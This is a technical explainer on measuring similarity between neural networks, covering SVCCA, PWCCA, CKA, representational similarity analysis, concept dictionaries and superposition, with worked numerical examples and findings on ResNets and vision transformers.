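# Comparing neural networks by layer similarity (SVCCA, CKA) and by shared concepts

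## What it means to compare two neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts numbers in the network called weights until the outputs match the right answers on many examples. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same task with the same photographs end up with different weights even when they perform equally well.

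Comparing two neural networks means finding out what they have in common internally. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that if a small network solves a task in the same way as a large one, researchers can study the small one and apply the explanation to the large one. Neuroscientists make similar comparisons between networks and brains.

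### Layers, activations and the activation matrix

A layer consists of units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation, and the layer passes all the activations to the next layer. To record how a layer behaves, a researcher shows the network a fixed set of inputs and writes the activations into a table called the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Suppose two networks, A and B, name birds from photographs. If the chosen layer of A has 512 neurons and the researcher shows A 10,000 photographs, the layer's activation matrix has 10,000 rows and 512 columns.

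Most comparison methods start from two such matrices, made with the same photographs in the same order. Each row holds the layer's response to one photograph, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all of them. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines what a neuron represents as its column. The results therefore depend on which photographs are used. For example, a neuron that responds only to penguins appears inactive if the set contains no penguins.

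The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so column 1 of A need not correspond to column 1 of B, nor column 2 to column 2. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which two networks each learned the boundary of an ellipse with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden neuron defines a straight line across the plane, and the lines of same-numbered neurons in the two networks differ in both position and angle.

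Sorting the columns would fix the order, but rotation is harder to undo. The activations for one photograph are a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Suppose one neuron of A responds to blue plumage and another to a hooked beak, so that a blue bird is at (1, 0) and a hook-beaked bird is at (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves the two birds to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both properties, and reordering the columns can't restore the original ones. The rotation still loses no information, because rotating the space back restores the original. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note this about the same example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

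The next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation of the activations. If X is the activation matrix and W is the next layer's weight matrix, then replacing X with XR and W with R⁻¹W leaves XW unchanged for any invertible matrix R, including a rotation. How freely a real network's activations can be rotated depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and properties of the input more likely to line up with them. Word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model) pass through no such function, so their axes are arbitrary.

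Width is the simplest obstacle. If B has 768 neurons where A has 512, no one-to-one pairing exists.

Raghu and colleagues show that comparing networks neuron by neuron can be misleading. They trained two small networks on the same toy task from different random weights and plotted the most active neurons of each. The curves looked unrelated. They then searched for combinations of neurons that matched across the two networks, and the resulting curves were nearly identical, apart from some flipped signs. A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences. A measure is invariant to a change, such as a rotation, if the change leaves its score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), lists six families of such changes, from reordering neurons to any invertible linear map plus a shift. A measure has to ignore enough of them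 to match networks that differ only in notation, but not so many that it cannot tell different networks apart.

### Similar outputs and similar representations

The same survey separates functional similarity, which concerns the outputs of two networks, from representational similarity, which concerns the activations of their inner layers. The share of photographs on which A and B name the same species is a measure of functional similarity. Outputs are easier to compare because each output column stands for the same species in both networks. Comparisons of inner layers need to be invariant to column order, but the same invariance applied to outputs would wrongly treat a network that is certain of "blue jay" as equal to one that is certain of "gull".

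Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks' outputs differ a great deal, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs don't show that the inner layers are similar. They may not even show that the networks behave alike in general, since two networks can agree on easy photographs and disagree on unusual ones.

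*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out exactly for a simple network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. For an input x, its output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations but not the output. This leaves so much freedom that, for a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues picked weights that solve the task and whose hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. The same hidden activations can also support different functions.

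This result concerns all the solutions that exist, including ones that training tends not to reach. When Braun and colleagues required the smallest possible weights, the pattern of similarities between the inputs' representations became unique and reflected the task. The result therefore shows that networks with equal outputs need not have equal representations, but it doesn't show how often trained networks differ this much.

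### Concepts, dictionaries and superposition

Researchers can break a layer's activity into parts and compare those instead of the whole layer. A concept is a component of that activity, such as a direction in the activation space, that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Much of the literature calls this a feature. One direction in a bird network might respond to the tail of a blue jay. A dictionary is the set of concept vectors that a researcher uses to decompose the layer's activations. For photographs of blue jays, it might contain one vector for the tail and another for the sky.

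Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, decompose the activation matrix A as A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one photograph contains. To find out what a concept responds to, a person looks at the photographs with the largest entries in that concept's column of U.

The most common tool for building large dictionaries is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few dictionary entries. The first half of the SAE takes an activation vector x and computes the strength of each entry, f(x) = ReLU(Vx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second half multiplies each dictionary vector by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector together. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt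 activations plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on average for a given token (a word or piece of a word). One entry responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Comparing two networks through such dictionaries leaves out the variance they don't explain.

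Dictionaries are often larger than the layers they describe because a layer can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Each neuron then takes part in several features. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

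Superposition works because rare features seldom appear together. In a two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, one neuron rises by 1 for blue plumage and falls by 1 for a hooked beak, and each property appears independently in a share p of the photographs. A decoder that treats positive values as "blue" and negative values as "hooked" is wrong only when both properties appear and cancel out, in p² of the photographs. It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half of that variance, however rare the features are. A test that uses a linear decoder can therefore miss information that the layer stores.

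A neuron that responds to several properties is weak evidence of superposition, though. The 45-degree turn produced two such neurons even though there were only two properties to store.

### Four meanings of "the same representation"

Suppose networks A and B name birds equally well and agree on nearly every photograph. Saying that their middle layers have "the same representation" could still mean any of four things.

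The weakest claim is that the same information can be read out of both layers. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define this to mean that each layer adds nothing about the species once the other is known. In practice the claim always depends on the decoder used to read the layers, which has limited power, as the one-neuron example suggests. A common test is stitching, in which a researcher trains a small map from A's layer into the remaining layers of B and checks whether the combined network still names the birds. Almudévar and Ortega also require a map from B to A, because there can be a good map into a layer that has discarded information even when there is no good map out of it. They call this property functional similarity, whereas the survey uses that term for similarity between the networks' outputs.

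A stronger claim is that both layers arrange the inputs similarly, so that photographs close together in A are also close together in B. A might place gulls next to terns, which have a similar shape, while B places gulls next to ducks, which also appear on water. The species could be read out of either layer even though the arrangements differ. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) base their measure, CKA, on this idea in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They compute the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network and then compare the two tables of similarities. Reordering the neurons or rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the result, and the two layers can have different widths.

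Saying that two networks are similar can also mean that they contain the same concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues illustrate their method with a pair of networks that share a concept for the sky background, while only one of them represents the blue jay's tail well. A and B could not differ like this if they arranged their photographs in exactly the same way, because one layer would then be a rotation of the other, and every direction in A would have a counterpart in B. But real layers match only approximately, so two layers can match closely even though one lacks a concept that few photographs show or that shifts the activations only a little.

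*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the claim that two networks share concepts. Translation means predicting one network's activations from the other's through their concepts. Concept consistency is stricter and requires the same photograph to activate the same numbered concepts in both networks. Dhimoila and colleagues found that methods that achieve one do not reliably achieve the other.

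The strongest claim is that both networks compute their outputs by the same steps. For example, networks A and B might each have a concept for the tail and a concept for the sky. A identifies blue jays by the tail and does not use the sky, while B relies on the sky, which is behind most of the blue jays in the collection. The two agree on ordinary photographs, but if a blue jay is photographed against a brick wall, or the sky concept is suppressed in both networks, only A still identifies the bird.

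Sun and Toneva built a test case in which each network's steps are known. The networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and check the result, and others look for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks, which are hand-built designs and variants derived from them, reach at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show which method a network uses.

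The four claims are not strictly ordered by strength. If B had all of A's concepts but gave the sky ten times as much weight, it would arrange the photographs differently.

### Three views and the questions that divide them

Researchers disagree about which of these claims to measure. Some think the geometry of the whole layer is the right thing to compare, and that a single similarity score such as SVCCA or CKA captures it. Others think concepts are the right unit, and Kondapaneni and colleagues object that a single number gives no insight into what makes two networks alike. Still others think shared computation can only be shown by interventions, which deliberately change a network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) give part of the reason for this third view in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, although their own solution compares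 weights. They argue that comparing outputs or activations on a sample of inputs can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether the layer scores are reliable. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* that different measures can lead to different conclusions about which systems are alike, and Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, built a benchmark of six tests for 24 such measures. The second is whether layer scores and concept comparisons agree when applied to the same networks. A disagreement would not necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because the third question is whether the concepts are stable enough to compare. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations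 while splitting one feature of the network into several dictionary entries. The fourth is whether similarity between layers or concepts shows that two networks share a computation.

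## The case for comparing whole layers with SVCCA and CKA

Comparing whole layers makes sense if trained networks spread each property of the input over many neurons, because a single neuron in one network may then have no counterpart in another. In that case, a fair measure should give the same score whichever axes a researcher uses to describe the layer's activations.

Raghu and colleagues tested this idea on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. They trained two networks from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to find the directions that corresponding layers shared. They then kept only the top few shared directions in a layer and measured the accuracy again, without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. When they kept random neurons or the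 most active ones instead, they needed far more of them to reach that accuracy. Even 100 well-chosen neurons could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions, which suggests that each direction involves at least five neurons on average.

This is good evidence for the whole-layer view, because the directions found by comparison with another network were the ones this network needed. It doesn't prove that the neuron axes are meaningless, and Raghu and colleagues left open how closely real representations line up with them.

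SVCCA compares layers' subspaces instead of individual neurons. With 10,000 photographs, a neuron's responses form a vector with 10,000 entries. The layer's subspace contains every response pattern that a weighted sum of its neurons can produce. Rotating the neuron axes changes these vectors but not the subspace.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936, measures how closely two such subspaces align. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs, with p neurons in X and at least p in Y. The researcher first centres both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the result.

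CCA then finds neuron weights w for X and v for Y that make the weighted sums Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA finds each later pair of sums the same way, except that each sum must be uncorrelated with those already found in its own layer, and it stops when there are p pairs.

A single calculation gives all the pairs. The quantity to maximise is

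wᵀXᵀYv / (‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖).

Substituting w = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) a and v = (YᵀY)^(−1/2) b turns the two lengths in the denominator into the lengths of a and b. The quantity becomes aᵀMb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where

M = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2).

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into two rotations and a set of stretches, called singular values. The singular values of M are the canonical correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, and mean CCA is their average.

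The substitution rescales each layer so that it varies equally in every direction. As a result, no invertible linear map of either layer changes the canonical correlations. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because the next layer's weights can undo any such map. But after rescaling, a direction with 90% of a layer's variance counts no more than one with a millionth of it. The rescaling can also make CCA unstable. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) points out that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a layer's condition number is large, meaning that the layer varies far more along its strongest direction than along its weakest.

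### SVCCA and PWCCA

Raghu and colleagues use an example to show the problem with counting every direction equally. Suppose layer P has 50 dimensions, and layers Q and R each have 200, of which 50 match P. The other 150 are noise in Q but carry other useful information in R. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 whether it compares P with Q or with R, even though P captures everything useful in Q and only part of what is useful in R.

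Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) addresses this by removing weak directions before comparing the layers. It applies SVD to each centred activation matrix to find the layer's directions in order of variance, and keeps the fewest that together explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on the remaining directions and averages the correlations. If the noise in layer Q is weak, Q is reduced to about 50 directions while R keeps far more, so the two cases differ in the number of directions kept. The averaged score is still 1 in both cases because it is taken over the 50 directions of the smaller layer, P.

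Convolutional layers need an extra step because they can have tens of thousands of neurons, one for each filter at each position in the image. Raghu and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to each filter's output, which leaves the correlations unchanged. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, the transform also splits the calculation into small independent blocks.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with weights. They compared each layer during training with its final state, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled. The 100 directions that had converged best by the middle of training stayed stable, while the 100 that had converged worst kept drifting. They concluded that the drifting directions were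 probably noise, and that including them in the average makes two layers look less alike than they are.

Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each canonical correlation a weight according to how much of the layer it accounts for:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum that CCA found in X, scaled to length one, and xⱼ is the column of neuron j. Morcos and colleagues tested the measures on artificial data that mixed shared signal with unshared noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, mean CCA fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA barely changed.

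PWCCA has two drawbacks. Its weights come only from X, so swapping the two layers can change the score. Rotating X can also change the score, because the formula sums the absolute values of dot products neuron by neuron. This brings back the dependence on axes that the method was meant to avoid. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence. The score then equals the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

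### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not match directions at all. For each layer, it starts from the table of dot products between every pair of inputs, K = XXᵀ for one layer and L = YYᵀ for the other. Such a table is called a Gram matrix. Its entry for photographs i and j is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. Both tables are n by n, whatever the widths of the layers. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

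CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

A rotation R turns X into XR but leaves the table K unchanged, because XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant scales every entry of K by the same factor, which cancels in the cosine.

The same score can be written in terms of neurons:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, YᵀX lists the covariance of every neuron in Y with every neuron in X. Agreement between the two tables of input similarities is therefore the same thing as total squared covariance between the neurons, suitably normalised. The neuron form is also cheaper when inputs outnumber neurons. For layers of 512 and 768 neurons and 10,000 photographs, its largest matrix has 768 rows instead of 10,000.

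Kornblith and colleagues compare CKA with CCA by writing both in terms of principal components, the directions that SVD finds in each layer. Let uᵢ be the response pattern of the i-th component of X and λᵢ its variance, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

SVCCA and CKA both add up the overlaps between components, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two components. If one shared component has ten times the amplitude of another in both layers, it has 100 times the variance in each layer and counts 10,000 times as much in CKA.

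Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between inputs, k(xᵢ, xⱼ). It then centres the similarity tables themselves, turning each table K into HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix with every entry 1/n. The cosine formula stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues tried the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. This kernel is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls towards 0 for distant pairs, so a small σ makes the score depend mostly on local structure. They set σ as a fraction of the median distance and found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most experiments. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the standard estimate for either version is too high when there are few inputs.

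### The link to representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of this kind for years. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed computing how dissimilar each pair of stimuli is within the brain and within a computer model, then comparing the two tables. This avoids having to match each unit of the model to a brain cell or a point in a brain scan, which nobody knows how to do. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) often uses distances where CKA uses dot products.

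Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that this difference is superficial. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring the table of distances removes the first two terms, because each is constant along a row or a column. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix, and the factor −2 cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore the same as RSA with centred squared distances compared by cosine.

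Most versions of RSA leave out the centring, which raises the scores. Williams gives an example with three stimuli in two dimensions where CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, its lowest possible value in that setting. Other versions compare only the rank order of the distances, and the equivalence with CKA does not cover them.

### Which differences a score should ignore

Constant shifts don't change any of the scores above, because the activations are centred. Reordering the neurons doesn't change them either. This includes PWCCA, whose weights are sums over all neurons, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as an exception. The scores differ in how they respond to the following changes.

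| Score | Rotation | Same scaling for all neurons | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged only if the same subspace survives the 99% cut |
| PWCCA | can change | unchanged | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| RBF CKA | unchanged | unchanged if σ follows the median distance | can change |

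Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not stay the same under every invertible linear map of a layer's activations. They prove that a score that does is uninformative once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Suppose a researcher shows 500 photographs to two layers of 512 neurons, and the 500 × 512 activation matrices X and Y both have rank 500, the highest possible. Adding 12 suitable rows to each gives square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. The same construction works for any two 500 × 512 matrices of rank 500, even if one is filled with random numbers. A score that is unchanged by every invertible map must therefore be the same for all of them.

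This happens in practice. The first layer of one small network in their experiments applies 16 filters to 32-by-32-pixel images, so it has 16,384 neurons, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

Their other argument is that training depends on how much the input varies in each direction. In a linear model, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the input varies most, so stretching some directions and shrinking others changes how the model learns, whereas rotating the input does not. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the largest principal components of a layer were similar in networks trained from different random weights. If the amount of variation along a direction affects learning and is consistent across networks, a score that ignores it loses meaningful information.

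Raghu and colleagues consider a network "the same" after changes that a later layer could undo, whereas Kornblith and colleagues consider it the same after changes that make no difference to training. The second standard seems more relevant for networks produced by ordinary training, because many of the solutions that an invertible map would allow never arise. But this argument shows only that strong directions matter, not that weak ones can be ignored.

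### Matching layers across random seeds

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, each starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used the score to find the most similar layer in another. If a score works well, that layer should usually be the one at the same depth. They left out the output layer, which left nine candidates, so a random guess would be right about 11% of the time.

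| Score | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

CKA found almost every layer, while the CCA family did little better than guessing at best. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so it must have systematically rated the wrong layers as more similar. Changing SVCCA's 99% threshold did not help. Normalisation also mattered, since the numerator of linear CKA alone found only 22.2% of the layers.

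The gap is much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part that reads the English sentence. Every sublayer had the same width, and they recorded activations for 75,804 tokens at four points in each one. All the scores did far better than guessing, but linear CKA often did worse than the others and beat mean CCA at only one of the four points.

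| Point in the sublayer | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| After layer normalisation | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| After rescaling each neuron | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| After the attention or feed-forward step | 94.9% | 86.0% |
| After adding the sublayer's input back | 90.9% | 73.6% |

CCA is invariant to rescaling individual neurons, so its accuracy stayed the same from the first row to the second, while CKA's rose by 17 percentage points. The strength of each neuron evidently helps to tell these sublayers apart. The other rows suggest that CKA's near-perfect result on the convolutional networks is partly due to the networks themselves, whose layers vary a great deal in width.

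The test also assumes that each layer's closest match is the layer at the same depth in the other network. In their benchmark of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues say that such tests are only as valid as the grouping they assume. The assumption is plausible for identical architectures, but two networks could in principle learn the same thing one layer apart. That is unlikely here, since CKA could hardly have scored 99.3% if layers at the same depth did not correspond.

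### Findings that other methods could check

Some results from layer scores agree with evidence of a different kind, which is another reason to take the scores seriously.

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer during training with its final state, and found that layers near the input settle first. They then froze the layers one after another from the input upwards, so that later training updated only the higher layers. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

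Morcos and colleagues measured PWCCA between 200 networks with the same architecture and different learning rates. The networks fell into five groups, which matched almost exactly the groups an earlier study had found by deleting parts of the networks and measuring how well they still performed. PWCCA, which is computed only from activations, therefore agreed with the results of an intervention. In another experiment, they trained five networks on correct labels and five on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Unweighted CCA showed the same broad pattern but did not show the rise in similarity in the last two layers of the networks trained on correct labels.

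CKA also revealed that many layers in a very deep network can add little. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers became very similar to the last one. As a check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA has since become one of the most widely used similarity measures, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025). Researchers have also used it to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks.

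### A worked example with four photographs

These findings all concern the broad structure of a layer. A small example shows what the same scores can miss. Four photographs of birds are each coded for three properties, with +½ if the property is present and −½ if it is absent.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁: blue plumage | +½ | +½ | −½ | −½ |
| u₂: hooked beak | +½ | −½ | +½ | −½ |
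| u₃: sky background | +½ | −½ | −½ | +½ |

Each layer in the example has two neurons. Each row has mean zero and length one, and the rows are uncorrelated.

In case A, the layers are X = [10u₁, u₂] and Y = [u₁, 10u₂]. Both contain the concepts "blue" and "hooked", but blue is stronger in X and hooked is stronger in Y. X and Y span the same subspace, so both canonical correlations and mean CCA are 1. For linear CKA, YᵀX has diagonal entries 10 and 10 and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 10² + 10² = 200. XᵀX has diagonal entries 100 and 1, and YᵀY has 1 and 100. Both have Frobenius norm √10001, so the denominator is 10001 and CKA is 200/10001, or about 0.02.

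CKA is so low because X arranges the birds by colour and Y arranges them by beak, as the Gram matrices show. In X, the similarity between photographs 1 and 2, which both show blue birds, is 24.75, and the similarity between photographs 1 and 3, which both show hooked beaks, is −24.75. In Y, these two values are swapped.

SVCCA gives an even lower score. The blue direction accounts for 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance in X, so SVCCA keeps only that direction. In Y, it keeps only the hooked direction. These two directions are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

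In case B, the layers are X = [10u₁, u₂] and Y = [10u₁, u₃]. They share the strong concept "blue" and differ in the weak one, which is "hooked" in X and "sky" in Y. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5. CKA is 10000/10001. SVCCA keeps only "blue" in both layers, so it gives 1.

| Score | Case A: same concepts, different strengths | Case B: different weak concept |
|---|---|---|
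| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| RSA, rank order of squared distances | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CKA and SVCCA scores are lowest for the layers that share both concepts and highest for the layers that share only one. Both measures reflect the high-variance directions, whether or not the concepts match. The scores are reasonable as a measure of how similarly the layers arrange the photographs, because the arrangements in case B are almost identical. But they are wrong in both cases as a measure of whether the layers contain the same concepts.

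Mean CCA happens to equal the share of concepts in common here, but the equality would not hold if each layer had a third independent neuron. Centred responses to four photographs have only three independent directions, so any two layers with three independent neurons have a mean CCA of 1, whatever the neurons respond to.

SVCCA's scores can also change sharply with a small change in concept strength. If the strong concepts had a strength of 9 instead of 10, they would explain 98.8% of the variance. That is below the 99% cut-off in the main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper, so SVCCA would keep both directions, and its scores would rise to 1 in case A and 0.5 in case B. The scores would rise in the same way under the rule in the paper's appendix, which applies the cut-off to the sum of the singular values, because the strong direction accounts for only 10/11 of that sum. Case A also shows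 that SVCCA is not invariant to every invertible linear map, although Raghu and colleagues and the survey by Lu and colleagues both say it is. Multiplying the columns of X by 0.1 and 10 gives Y, but SVCCA gives a score of 0 for X compared with Y and 1 for X compared with itself.

The strength of a concept in CKA depends on how many neurons represent it as well as on their activations. A hundred identical neurons that respond as u₁ produce the same Gram matrix as one neuron that responds as 10u₁. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can be exactly aligned in the paper's weak sense without having a high linear CKA, because scaling or duplicating features changes how heavily CKA weights them. Exact alignment gives a perfect score once the calculation removes the effects of scaling and duplication.

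Real layers have many more directions, but they show the same pattern. Kornblith and colleagues found that what two CIFAR-10 networks had in common lay mainly in the directions with the largest variance. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 units, the networks shared about ten directions, one for each class. A high CKA between two such layers is therefore little evidence that the other 54 or so directions match.

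*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports an experiment close to case B. It adjusts artificial data step by step to raise their similarity to a reference dataset, and tracks which principal components of the reference the data capture. With CKA as the target, the data captured the highest-variance component early and a lower-variance one only when the score was already high. When the two components had about the same variance, the data captured both.

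The weaker component appeared sooner when the target was angular Procrustes similarity, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining angle. Procrustes adds up singular values, while CKA adds up their squares, so weak directions count for more in Procrustes. In case B, the cosine of the Procrustes angle is 100/101, so the missing concept lowers it by about 1%, compared with 0.01% for CKA. A 1% drop is easier to detect but still small for layers that differ in one of their two concepts.

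## What layer comparison showed about vision transformers and convolutional networks

By 2021, transformers could classify images at least as well as convolutional networks, although the two process images differently. In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer responds only to a small area of the image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Even in the first layer, attention can combine information from any two tokens, however far apart they are.

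In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to test whether the two kinds of network represent images in the same way. They started with the CKA heatmap, which shows the score for every pair of layers.

### How to read a CKA heatmap

Both axes of a heatmap list layers from input to output, and brighter cells mark pairs of layers with higher CKA. If both axes show the same network, the diagonal compares each layer with itself, so its score is always 1. A representation that changes steadily with depth produces a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance from it. An abrupt change produces bright squares with dark areas between them. If the axes show different networks, the brightest cell in a row marks the other network's closest match to that layer, which may be at another depth.

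Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, made such heatmaps for ResNets, which are convolutional networks with skip connections that add the input of a group of layers back to its output. Small ResNets produced a checkerboard, because activations recorded just after an addition resemble each other more than they resemble activations recorded inside a group. Some of the pattern therefore depends on where the researcher records the activations.

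Computing CKA in the ordinary way requires holding every layer's activations for the whole dataset in memory. Nguyen and colleagues instead processed the test images in batches of 256. They computed the numerator of CKA and the two terms of its denominator for each batch, averaged each quantity over the batches, and then took the ratio. Averaging does not remove the bias of the standard estimate, so they used an unbiased one. They proved that the average then approaches the value for the whole dataset, whatever the batch size.

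### The block structure in large networks

As Nguyen and colleagues made their ResNets deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared in the later part of the heatmap, where CKA rated a long run of consecutive layers as nearly identical. They called this the block structure. Narrower networks also developed it when they had less training data, so it depends on a network's capacity relative to its data.

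One principal component explained most of the variance in each layer inside the square, and the layers shared that component. Removing it nearly erased the square. Two other experiments suggested that some of these layers were redundant. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations hardly improved from one end of the square to the other, and deleting groups of layers from the middle of the network barely changed accuracy. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared networks trained starting from different random weights, the layers inside one network's square were very unlike those inside another's.

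In a later paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the cause to a few images that activated these layers far more strongly than the rest did. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different starting weights. When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images, the square disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

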